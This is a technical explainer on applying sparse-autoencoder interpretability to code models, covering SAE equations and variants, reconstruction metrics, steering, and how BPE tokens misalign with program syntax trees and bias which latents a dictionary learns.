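# Sparse autoencoders on code: applying dictionary-learning interpretability to programming languages

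## Sparse autoencoders and code models: the background

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal state with a small number of active units out of thousands or millions. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas many SAE units respond to one thing that a person can name, such as the apostrophe or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers developed the method mostly on prose. Since 2025 some have applied it to source code, where they can use a parser or a test to settle questions that require a reader's judgement in prose.

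### One vector for each token

A language model's tokeniser splits text into tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary that often don't match the words and symbols of a program. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which assign each token a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a probability for every possible next token.

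A language model has one vector per token at each layer, and an SAE processes these vectors one at a time (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, each residual stream vector has 512 numbers.

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties of text (features) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, or combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually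 perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at any one token. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a requirement for superposition, because if features were active most of the time, interference between them would cancel the benefit of representing more of them.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model in which each neuron represented a single feature. They forced most neurons to be silent during training, but the neurons still came to represent mixtures of features. They explain why with a toy case in which a single on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. They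 therefore left the language model unchanged and looked for the directions after training. Superposition is still a hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call useful but not much tested. Some features may occupy curved surfaces of several dimensions rather than single directions.

### The equations

Write x for the activation, the vector that the SAE has to rebuild, and z for the list of latents, the SAE's own units. There are many more latents than numbers in x. The encoder computes the latents and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

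z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and b are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. Column j of D, written dⱼ, is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction x̂, so x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of a few directions. The full set of directions is the dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a large collection of probes (simple classifiers on activations) that nobody has labeled yet.

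Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of activations to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity term, where S grows with the activity of the latents and λ sets the weight of S. The formula has no term for whether a latent has a meaning. Researchers have found empirically that many latents do, but they have to check each one.

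Three versions are in common use.

- The ReLU version of Bricken and colleagues sets negative values to zero and takes for S the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty).
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest latents, zeroes the rest and needs no sparsity term.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and takes for S the number of active latents.

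A made-up example shows the difference. Let x be (1.28, 1.54, 1.00) and let the dictionary have five directions of length 1. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and b is zero, so each latent's raw score is the dot product of x with its direction.

| Latent | Direction | Raw score | ReLU, offset −0.15 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.000 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
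| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.032 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | | | (1.11, 1.48, 0.85) | (1.20, 1.60, 1.00) | (1.20, 1.60, 1.00) |
| Squared error | | | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Two active latents reconstruct the activation almost exactly. A ReLU with no offset would keep all five and do slightly worse, with an error of 0.011, because overlapping directions count the same content twice. The offset of −0.15 removes the stray scores, and every latent needs an offset because even those that matter here will have stray scores at other tokens. But the offset also subtracts 0.15 from the two active latents. The L1 penalty lowers activations too, because it grows with their size instead of only counting how many are nonzero. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and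 both TopK and JumpReLU avoid it by separating the choice of latents from the estimate of their strength.

JumpReLU is difficult to train because its threshold is a step, which has no slope for the training procedure to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a slope from the scores close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and manual and automated studies rated the latents of both kinds about equally interpretable. Both designs are still used. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for Alibaba's Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it slightly better than TopK and it had performed well in practice. JumpReLU also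 lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it.

### Measuring the copy

L0 is the average number of active latents per token; in the example it is 2. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and all three had an L0 below 300. The largest was effectively smaller than its 34 million latents suggest, because about 65% of them were dead, meaning that they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

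Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the example were zero, the SAE would leave 0.01 out of 5.01 unexplained and score 99.8%. Real figures are lower; Templeton and colleagues report at least 65%. The remainder is the reconstruction error, which may contain features that the dictionary lacks.

The rise in prediction loss tests whether what the reconstruction leaves out matters to the model. Researchers replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the later layers as usual, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. This measure can change independently of variance explained. When He and colleagues compared SAEs with about 80 and about 160 active latents, variance explained hardly changed, but the model's predictions generally worsened less with the larger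 number.

How good an SAE looks depends heavily on the scale used to report the rise in loss. Gao et al. trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on a common scale where zero stands for deleting the activation. High scores are easy to get on this scale because deleting the residual stream wrecks a model. Gao et al. preferred to estimate the pretraining compute needed to train a model that predicts as badly as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of GPT-4's own. They also point out that good scores on these measures don't guarantee meaningful latents, since an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and contain no structure. The scores are also averages over a particular set of texts. He et al. measured theirs on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages on which they had also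 trained the SAEs, so the numbers may not hold for a Java repository.

### Steering

Since each latent has a direction, one can add that direction to the activation while the model runs and watch what changes in the output. In its simplest form the formula is

x′ = x + αdⱼ

where α sets the strength. Adding three times direction 4 to the activation in the example turns (1.28, 1.54, 1.00) into (1.28, 3.34, −1.40), and the later layers work from the altered vector.

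Templeton and colleagues instead clamp a latent, holding it at a chosen value c at every token. This gives x′ = x + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ, so the size of the change depends on how active the latent already was. They keep the reconstruction error in place to isolate the effect of the edit. If the model received only the edited reconstruction, its behaviour could also change because of whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

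Steering gives causal evidence that a list of activating examples cannot, but it may not show how the model works without steering. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to set latents to values outside the range seen in training to get interesting results; they set their Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum. Such a large change may put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accept a controlled edit as evidence of what the edit does, but require further evidence before concluding that the unedited model works the same way.

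### What is different about code

A code model is a language model trained on source code and used to write, complete or classify programs. Some, such as GraphCodeBERT, were trained specifically on code and natural language about code. Others are general models whose training text includes programs. The early SAE studies of code used general models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) studied Gemma-2-2b.

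A transformer processes a program as a sequence of tokens, like any other text, so the equations above apply unchanged. But code differs from English in ways that matter for interpreting latents. Its grammar is exact, without the exceptions and tolerated mistakes of English, so every bracket and keyword has a definite place in a nested structure. Programmers also invent names freely. Renaming a variable consistently throughout a file normally leaves the program's behavior unchanged, whereas swapping a word in an essay rarely preserves the meaning. Renaming therefore gives researchers a clean way to tell a latent that tracks a variable's spelling from one that tracks its role. Related tokens can also be far apart in code. A name on line 400 may depend on a definition on line 12, and one wrong letter breaks the link. An SAE encodes each token's vector separately, so it can register such a link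 only if attention has already brought the information to that token.

The largest difference between code and prose is probably that code can be checked with outside tools. To judge whether prose latents were specific, Templeton and colleagues had another language model grade the text on which each one fired. They turned to code to study more sophisticated latents, because it permits precise statements about correctness and variable types. Three kinds of tool supply such statements, and a short Python function shows what each can verify.

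```
def mean(values: list[float]) -> float:
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

A parser checks that the text follows the language's grammar and returns a syntax tree, which represents the program's nested structure. It rejects the function if the last bracket is missing, but accepts it if `values` is misspelled as `valeus` in the last line, because an undefined name is still valid syntax.

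A type checker catches the misspelling, since it has to trace every name to a definition. It also checks that operations fit the types of the values they receive, as far as the program declares those types or the checker can infer them. The Java compiler enforces this, whereas in Python the check is optional and often partial. If the programmer writes `total * len(values)` in place of the division, the types still fit, so the checker reports no error.

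A test catches that error, because the faulty function returns 12 for the input [2, 4] when the right answer is 3. But a test suite checks behaviour only on the inputs it contains, so the original function passes this test even though it crashes on an empty list. Research that uses test results as labels has the same limit. Tahimic and Cheng count a generated program as correct if it passes three test cases, but such a program may still fail on other inputs.

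### From 2023 to 2026

Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues used the small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, from which they learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In 2024, researchers tested whether the method would scale. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in May, and Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 in June. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, which provided outside researchers with ready-made dictionaries for open models. Work focused on code followed in 2025, with a Java study by Melo and colleagues in May and a Python study by Tahimic and Cheng in October. Tahimic and Cheng describe their study as the first use of SAEs on representations of code, but the Java study preceded it.

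A 2026 critical survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies. Without dismissing the method, they argue that four claims each need separate evidence: that an SAE has recovered the structure it was meant to find, that a latent's description predicts when it fires, that the latent takes part in the model's computation, and that it is useful for some task. The evidence for usefulness is mixed. In one comparison they cite, on making a model answer in a chosen language, steering along a direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, while steering with an SAE scored 42.3. The choice of layer also differed, so they do not attribute the gap to the SAE alone. *Steering LLMs?*, by contrast, claims that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering.

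They advise starting with an ordinary supervised probe when the target is known in advance, and using an SAE when one wants a reusable set of features for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The advice is especially relevant to source code because parsers, type checkers and tests produce labels with almost no effort, so one could also train a probe for most questions an SAE might be used to study about a program.

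## Tokens that do not match the grammar

A parser labels the symbols of a program, such as names, brackets and keywords, whereas an SAE produces a list of latents for each token. To check latents against a syntax tree, researchers therefore have to match tokens to symbols. Token and symbol boundaries often differ in code, because the tokenisers of current language models build tokens from characters that frequently occur together, without regard to grammar.

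### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most of these tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) describes a version whose vocabulary starts with single bytes, which can represent any text. The training program counts all pairs of adjacent tokens in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size is about 49,000 tokens for the code model StarCoder2 and 151,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The tokeniser then encodes new text by applying these merges in the same order.

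A made-up corpus of punctuation shows the effect. Suppose that `():` occurs five times, `):` four times and `()` three times.

| Step | Counts of adjacent pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `)` and `:` 9 times, `(` and `)` 8 times | `):` |
| 2 | `(` and `):` 5 times, `(` and `)` 3 times | `():` |
| 3 | `(` and `)` 3 times | `()` |

With these merges, the line `if ready():` ends in the single token `():`, while the line `if check(ready()):` ends in two tokens, `()` and `):`. The bracket that closes the call to `ready` has the same grammatical role in both lines but is part of a different token in each.

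Before a tokeniser counts pairs to merge, a set of rules splits the text into chunks, and no merge may cross a chunk boundary. The usual rule splits before a space, so a word's token includes the space before it. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tokenisers don't split between neighbouring punctuation characters, so these can merge freely.

The following function shows what BPE can do to ordinary code.

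```
def mean(rawVals):
    total = sum(rawVals)
    return total / len(rawVals)
```

Here is an illustrative split, with ␣ for a space, ↵ for a line break and | between tokens:

```
def | ␣mean | (raw | Vals | ):↵
␣␣␣ | ␣total | ␣= | ␣sum | (raw | Vals | )↵
␣␣␣ | ␣return | ␣total | ␣/ | ␣len | (raw | Vals | )
```

The name `rawVals` is split across two tokens, the first of which also contains the bracket before it. The token `):↵` closes the parameter list and ends both the function's header and the line. Three of the four spaces in each indentation form one token, and the fourth is part of the next word's token. No particular tokeniser produced this split, and the indentation tokens are only an illustration, but *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives real examples of most of its peculiarities: `(String` as one token, `():` and a line break as one token, and the name `sortedLst` in three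 pieces, `sorted`, `L` and `st`, under Llama 3's tokeniser.

### How often tokens and symbols disagree

Xu and colleagues measured the disagreement for punctuation in 200 snippets from each of six programming languages. They counted how often a punctuation character is followed by more text in the same token. The split above would score 6 out of 9, or 67%. All three opening brackets share a token with the name that follows, two closing brackets share one with a line break or a colon, and the colon shares one with a line break.

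| Tokeniser | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go | PHP | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 68.08% | 65.31% | 61.35% | 55.75% | 52.52% | 62.41% |
| Hunyuan | 66.28% | 63.53% | 59.78% | 53.23% | 51.32% | 59.07% |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.67% | 62.05% | 59.33% | 52.86% | 50.99% | 57.87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 60.66% | 57.90% | 52.07% | 50.09% | 55.61% |
| Gemma | 25.11% | 24.90% | 23.81% | 16.21% | 32.77% | 16.98% |

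Every tokeniser except Gemma's has a rate above 50% in every language. (Xu and colleagues give Gemma's rate as 16.98% in their text, but that is the figure for Ruby alone.) Qwen 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have identical rates on code even though their rates on Chinese differ widely. This suggests that the rules for splitting text matter more here than the rest of the vocabulary.

Gemma's low rates matter because much SAE research uses Gemma models, including both early studies of code and all work with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. With Gemma's tokeniser, about three quarters of punctuation edges in Python fall at the end of a token, so a closing bracket often has its own activation. Fewer than a third do with the tokeniser of Qwen 3, the model family for which He and colleagues trained their dictionaries. A latent that tracks closing brackets in a Gemma dictionary may therefore have no clear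 counterpart in a Qwen dictionary, and findings about syntax may not carry over. The size of the difference is uncertain for Gemma 2, which Tahimic and Cheng studied, because Xu and colleagues label the row only "Gemma" and ran their experiments on Gemma 3.

### Whether the split affects the model

These mismatches matter partly because models treat different splits of the same code differently. Xu and colleagues tested this with a copying task built from 300 short Python programs. They gave a model a program to repeat, along with the beginning of the repetition, cut off in the middle of a merged token. For example, the prompt might end with `def main()` where the original has the single token `():`. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 5.05% of cases, compared with 88.48% when the cut came just before the merged token. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

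The model fails because its tokeniser always wrote `():` as one token during training, so `()` never appeared before a separate `:`. A `()` token on its own is therefore good evidence that no colon comes next. Gemma has fewer merged tokens but still has this problem. In the cases its tokeniser did produce, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 3.95%.

An SAE activation at a lone `)` may therefore also carry information about which characters do not follow, so it may differ from the activation at `):` in more than the presence of a colon. DeepSeek-V3 may be an exception because its developers randomly split some merged punctuation during training, but they did not publish a test of the effect.

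Li and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with TokDrift, a framework that rewrites programs so that they tokenise differently but do the same thing. Six of its 24 rules change the style of names, such as from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and the other 18 insert a space where the language allows one, such as changing `):` to `) :`. They applied the rules one at a time to Python and Java programs and gave the results to nine models, three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The models had to fix bugs, translate programs between Python and Java, or describe a program well enough that a model could rebuild it from the description. The researchers ran tests to check whether each answer was correct.

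Their main measure, sensitivity, is the share of rewritten programs on which the answer switches from correct to incorrect or the reverse. It averaged 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Overall accuracy changed less because gains and losses partly cancelled out. Averaged over the nine models, a rule's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.90 percentage points to a gain of 0.32. The largest drop for a single model was in Llama 3 8B, which fell from 43.15% to 34.88% on Java programs with a space after every operator. Extra spaces could also help. In one translation task, a model misnamed a function when the tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but translated the program correctly when a space after the dot changed the tokens to `.` and `␣factorial`.

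These numbers probably overstate the effect of tokenisation alone. The naming rules change how names are spelled as well as how they are split, and the spacing rules produce code that programmers rarely write. On GitHub, Li and colleagues found `( )` in Java only 0.14% as often as `()`, so a model may handle it badly just because it is unfamiliar. Comparing programs within the naming rules comes closer to isolating the effect of the split. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, sensitivity was 10.82% on programs where at least one name broke into different pieces after the rewrite, and 6.61% where all the pieces stayed the same. The gap could still have another cause, since the two groups of programs may differ in length or difficulty.

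Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations at the last token of each original piece of code and the last token of its rewritten version. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the end. The model thus seems to recover much of what the two versions have in common, so a dictionary for a middle layer should depend less on how the code is split into tokens than one for an early layer. But for two rules, which turn `()` into `( )` and `).` into `) .`, similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that the same latents fire, because two vectors can share a large component and still differ in the small one that a latent tracks.

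### Tokens the model has hardly seen

BPE also creates tokens that are nearly useless. If one large repository repeats a long name thousands of times, BPE can build a token for it, even though no other project uses that name. The token then rarely or never appears in training, so the model learns little about it. Chizhov and colleagues call such tokens under-trained. StarCoder2 has one for a name that contains misspelled "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, along with tokens for the fragments that BPE merged to build it.

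The candidates for under-trained tokens were the 2% of each vocabulary whose input vectors lie closest to those of tokens known to be unused. In StarCoder2, 44% of these candidates were names of variables or functions, or parts of such names, compared with 1.2% in CodeGemma and 0.1% in Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the candidates in the latter two models, which have much larger vocabularies, were text in non-Latin scripts. Because the 2% cut-off is fixed, these shares show which kinds of token are candidates, not how many tokens are under-trained.

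Under-trained tokens could mislead anyone who labels latents. Training has barely moved such a token's input vector from its starting value, so a latent that fires on the token may reflect that value instead of any property of code. The SAE will also have had few chances to learn to reconstruct the token's activations. When a latent seems to stand for one peculiar identifier, it is therefore worth checking whether that identifier is a rare token.

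### What reaches the dictionary

None of these tokenisation studies trained an SAE, so their consequences for dictionaries are inferred here from how an SAE works. A single activation may have to represent several grammatical events. At `):↵`, the model may need to represent both that a parameter list has closed and that a block is about to begin. Suppose it does this with two perpendicular unit vectors, u and v, so that the activation is u + v. A dictionary with a latent for each direction needs two active latents, whose activations sum to 2. A dictionary with one latent for the combination, in the direction (u + v)/√2, needs only that latent, with an activation of √2, about 1.41.

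Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the one with the combined latent has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty sums activations or counts active latents. If the two events often occur together, training may therefore favour a latent for the combination. The dictionary might then have a bracket latent that fires on a lone `)` but not on `):↵`. A comparison with parser output would count this as a miss, although the activation might still contain the information about the bracket.

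A name can be split across several tokens, which spreads one symbol over several activations. If `(rawVals` is split into `(raw` and `Vals`, the activation at `(raw` cannot depend on `Vals` in a model that reads from left to right. A latent for the variable `rawVals` can fire at `Vals` at the earliest, and only if attention has carried information about `raw` to that position. Even then, the next token might extend the name to `rawValsSorted`, so the full name may be identifiable only at the token after it.

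The same symbol can also appear in different tokens. The name `rawVals` begins with the token `(raw` after an opening bracket but `␣raw` after a space, and a closing bracket may appear as `)`, `):↵`, `()` or `():`. In early layers, where the activations for different tokenizations have little in common, an SAE may learn a separate latent for each version. A claim that a latent tracks closing brackets in general should therefore be tested on all the tokens that contain one.

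### Reading a name spread over several tokens

Researchers can read a name at its last piece or combine the latents from all its pieces. The last piece is the natural choice in a model that processes text from left to right, because only its activation can depend on the whole name. Evidence from prose supports reading late. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, took 500 words that are normally single tokens, split each in two, such as `air` and `port`, and tried to identify the original word among the 500. Using a vector for the first piece, they identified between 29.0% and 58.2% of the words, depending on the model. Using the mean of both pieces, they identified between 23.4% and 66.8%. Using a vector derived from the activations in a neutral sentence placed after the word, they identified at least 98.0% in all five models.

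This result shows that information about a word split into several pieces remains readable after the word has ended, so the token after a name is worth checking too. It doesn't show that averaging fails for SAEs, because the vectors for the pieces appear to be the fixed directions of the individual tokens, which lack whatever attention adds when a model processes the pieces in context. Gong and colleagues also point out that a plain average loses order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. With fixed token directions, `rawVals` and `valsRaw` would be similarly hard to tell apart.

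Saad, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code*, tested averaging on programs. They replaced the vectors of a name's pieces with one vector inside six code models, either their plain mean or a weighted mean

x′ = Σ αⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector of piece j. The weights αⱼ add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(w · xⱼ) for a learned vector w. When they merged the pieces right at the input, CodeBERT's score for detecting vulnerable C and C++ functions fell from 93.86 to 91.69 with the plain mean and to 92.04 with learned weights. (The score is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the maximum.) Merging in the last three of its twelve layers roughly matched the unmerged model, and with learned weights it could do slightly better. Translation from Java to C# was less sensitive to the layer, and early merging sometimes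 improved it.

The vulnerability results suggest that a name's pieces can be averaged with little loss only after the model has processed them in context. However, Saad and colleagues trained the models further with the merging in place, which let the remaining layers adapt. An SAE receives no such adjustment. CodeBERT also reads in both directions, so even the first piece of a name can carry information about the last. Saad and colleagues left out left-to-right models because such a model cannot merge pieces it has yet to generate. A researcher could still combine latents after such a model has read a finished program.

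Researchers who combine latents across tokens should encode each token before pooling. Suppose a latent's raw scores on two tokens are 1.2 and −0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. Encoding first gives activations of 1.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. Averaging the two tokens' vectors first gives a raw score of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the latent appears inactive. The SAE was also not trained on averaged vectors.

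The choice between mean and maximum depends on the question. The mean dilutes a latent that fires only once. If a latent fires with strength 2 on only the last of a name's four pieces, its mean is 0.5, while on a single-piece name it would be 2. The maximum keeps the peak but tends to be higher for long spans, because each extra token is another chance for a stray activation. A latent that fires at random on 2% of tokens will fire at least once in about 10% of five-token spans and about 45% of thirty-token spans. Anyone who uses the maximum to compare whole statements with short names therefore needs control spans of equal length.

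For most work on names, a latent's activation on the last token of the name is probably the best default. Taking the maximum over all of the name's tokens widens the search to latents that fire earlier in the name. Neither method helps with merged punctuation, where one token covers several grammatical symbols.

### Changing the tokeniser

A more direct remedy is to make the tokens follow the grammar. Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *LangMAP*, do this without changing a model's vocabulary. Ordinary BPE can miss a good split even when the vocabulary contains the right pieces. In the German word *Rathaus* (city hall), an early merge of `t` and `h` makes the split into `Rat` and `haus` impossible. LangMAP instead gives each token v a probability φ(v) and chooses, among all possible splits of a text, the one with the largest product

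φ(v₁) × φ(v₂) × … × φ(vₘ)

It estimates a separate set of probabilities for each language, including each programming language, and keeps the split that scores highest under any of them.

Meister and colleagues measured LangMAP's benefit for code by parsing 100 files in each of nine programming languages and calculating the fraction of syntax-tree leaves, the smallest units of the tree, that start and end at token boundaries. LangMAP raised this fraction in all 72 combinations of eight tokenisers and nine languages, by 0.027 on average and by 0.022 for Gemma 2. The fraction rose by 0.030 for brackets and other delimiters, 0.028 for names and only 0.003 for keywords. A name split into several tokens still counts as aligned if it starts and ends at token boundaries, so they measured splitting separately. The share of names split into more than one token fell by only 0.009.

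The improvement is consistent but small, and nobody has shown that it helps a code model. Meister and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on code. In their experiments with natural languages, most differences in grammatical accuracy were not significant, and models predicted text slightly worse with LangMAP than with their original tokeniser. They also report that, without fine-tuning, a new split systematically harms performance on languages the model was already trained on, because the training text was split differently.

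An SAE researcher could force a tokeniser to split `):` into `)` and `:`, but the copying task shows that most models assign a low probability to that colon. The model would be reading unfamiliar input, so latents found in its activations might reveal little about its normal processing. Training a model on the new splits avoids that problem but changes the activations, so the researcher also needs a new dictionary.

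Chizhov and colleagues propose a remedy for under-trained tokens that also requires a new model. They change BPE training to skip merges found in too few repositories. Since a merged token cannot occur in more repositories than its parts do, skipping one merge also rules out every longer token that would contain it. When they required at least 20 repositories, the number of tokens that appeared in a sample of newer Java code rose from 19,585 to 20,741, and compression improved slightly. The change produces fewer tokens for strings peculiar to single projects, but it is not designed to align tokens with the grammar.

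### Mapping tokens to the syntax tree

When the model and dictionary already exist, it is most practical to keep the original tokens and record exactly how they overlap with the syntax tree. The overlap can be computed from character positions, because both a tokeniser and a parser can output where each unit starts and ends in the source text. The procedure has five steps.

1. Give the tokeniser and the parser exactly the same text, without reformatting it. If one counts bytes and the other counts characters, convert the positions to the same unit, since an accented letter in a comment takes more than one byte.
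2. List each token as an interval from a to b, where a is the position of its first character and b is the position just after its last. Leave out any markers that the tokeniser adds to the text.
3. List each leaf of the syntax tree in the same way, from c to d.
4. Link a token to a leaf whenever they share at least one character, which is the case when max(a, c) is smaller than min(b, d). Store all the links, not just the first.
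5. For larger units such as a parameter list, find the smallest node of the tree that contains the whole token, apart from any space at its start or line break at its end. Record separately whether the token includes the first or last character of a larger node.

Applied to the first line of the example, `def mean(rawVals):`, the procedure gives the following links, with positions counted from 0.

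| Token | Interval | Leaves it overlaps | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0 to 3 | `def` | exact match |
| `␣mean` | 3 to 8 | `mean` | match apart from the leading space |
| `(raw` | 8 to 12 | `(` and `rawVals` | straddles two leaves |
| `Vals` | 12 to 16 | `rawVals` | last piece of a name |
| `):↵` | 16 to 19 | `)` and `:` | straddles two leaves |

The smallest node that contains `(raw` is the parameter list, and the smallest that contains `):↵` is the whole function definition, because the colon lies outside the parameter list. A token made only of spaces overlaps no leaf. It can go without a label in most languages, but Python uses indentation to mark the extent of a block, so it is better to record the depth of the line's block.

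Before scoring latents against node types, an analysis needs a rule for labelling tokens that straddle two leaves. Assigning each token to the leaf it overlaps most is simple, but it labels `(raw` as a name, ignoring the bracket, and produces a tie for `):↵`. Dropping all straddling tokens gives clean labels, but with most tokenisers it would discard a large share of the punctuation, and the remaining brackets would be an unusual sample. Keeping every label is the safest default. A latent that fires on `):↵` then counts as correct for both closing brackets and colons, which is lenient, so the analysis should also report its score on tokens that overlap only one leaf. If a supposed bracket latent scores well on the full set but never fires on a lone `)`, it probably tracks the merged token rather than the bracket.

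## What a dictionary trained on prose misses in code

Matching tokens to a syntax tree can reveal a latent only if the dictionary contains it. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and its training text largely determines which properties get one. General-purpose dictionaries are trained mostly on prose, so a construct that programmers use every day may have no latent of its own.

### How frequency decides which latents exist

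Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of all tokens, and each firing lowers the squared reconstruction error by Δ on average. A JumpReLU SAE pays a penalty of λ for every active latent, so this one lowers the average training loss by

g = p(Δ − λ)

Because a rare latent incurs the penalty λ only when it fires, its gain g is positive whenever the error it removes, Δ, is larger than λ, however small its firing probability p is. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, derive a matching result for a latent's threshold. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the threshold is the average error removed at the threshold minus λ, all multiplied by the density of scores there. Rarity makes this density small, which slows training but doesn't change where the threshold settles.

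Rarity matters because the number of latents is limited. If the least useful latent in the dictionary has a gain of g₀, a new direction earns its place roughly when

pΔ > pλ + g₀

A latent enters the dictionary only if its frequency times the error it removes exceeds its sparsity penalty plus the gain of the latent it displaces. This condition is simplified because it treats latents as independent, although they overlap. TopK has no sparsity coefficient λ, but frequency still multiplies the error removed.

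A made-up example shows the effect on code. The mixture is 95% prose and 5% code, and λ is 1. The word `for` inside a Python list comprehension, as in `[f(x) for x in xs]`, occurs once in 200 tokens of code and never in prose. A latent for it would remove an error of 3 per firing. The competing latent tracks calendar dates, which occur once in 500 tokens of prose and once in 20,000 tokens of code, and it removes an error of 2 per firing.

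| Latent | Training text | Firings per million tokens | Gain per firing | Gain per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` in a comprehension | mixture | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Calendar date | mixture | about 1,900 | 1 | about 1,900 |
| `for` in a comprehension | code only | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Calendar date | code only | 50 | 1 | 50 |

If the least useful latent gains 1,000 per million tokens, a dictionary trained on the mixture learns a latent for dates but none for comprehensions. A dictionary trained on code alone does the reverse, even though the model and its activations are the same.

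More training text of the same kind wouldn't help. At 250 occurrences per million tokens, a run of 4 billion tokens contains a million comprehensions, so the SAE has plenty of examples and lacks only a latent for them. It reconstructs their activations from broader latents, perhaps one for the word "for" and one for Python in general, and leaves the rest as reconstruction error. A researcher who searches such a dictionary for comprehensions could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent them.

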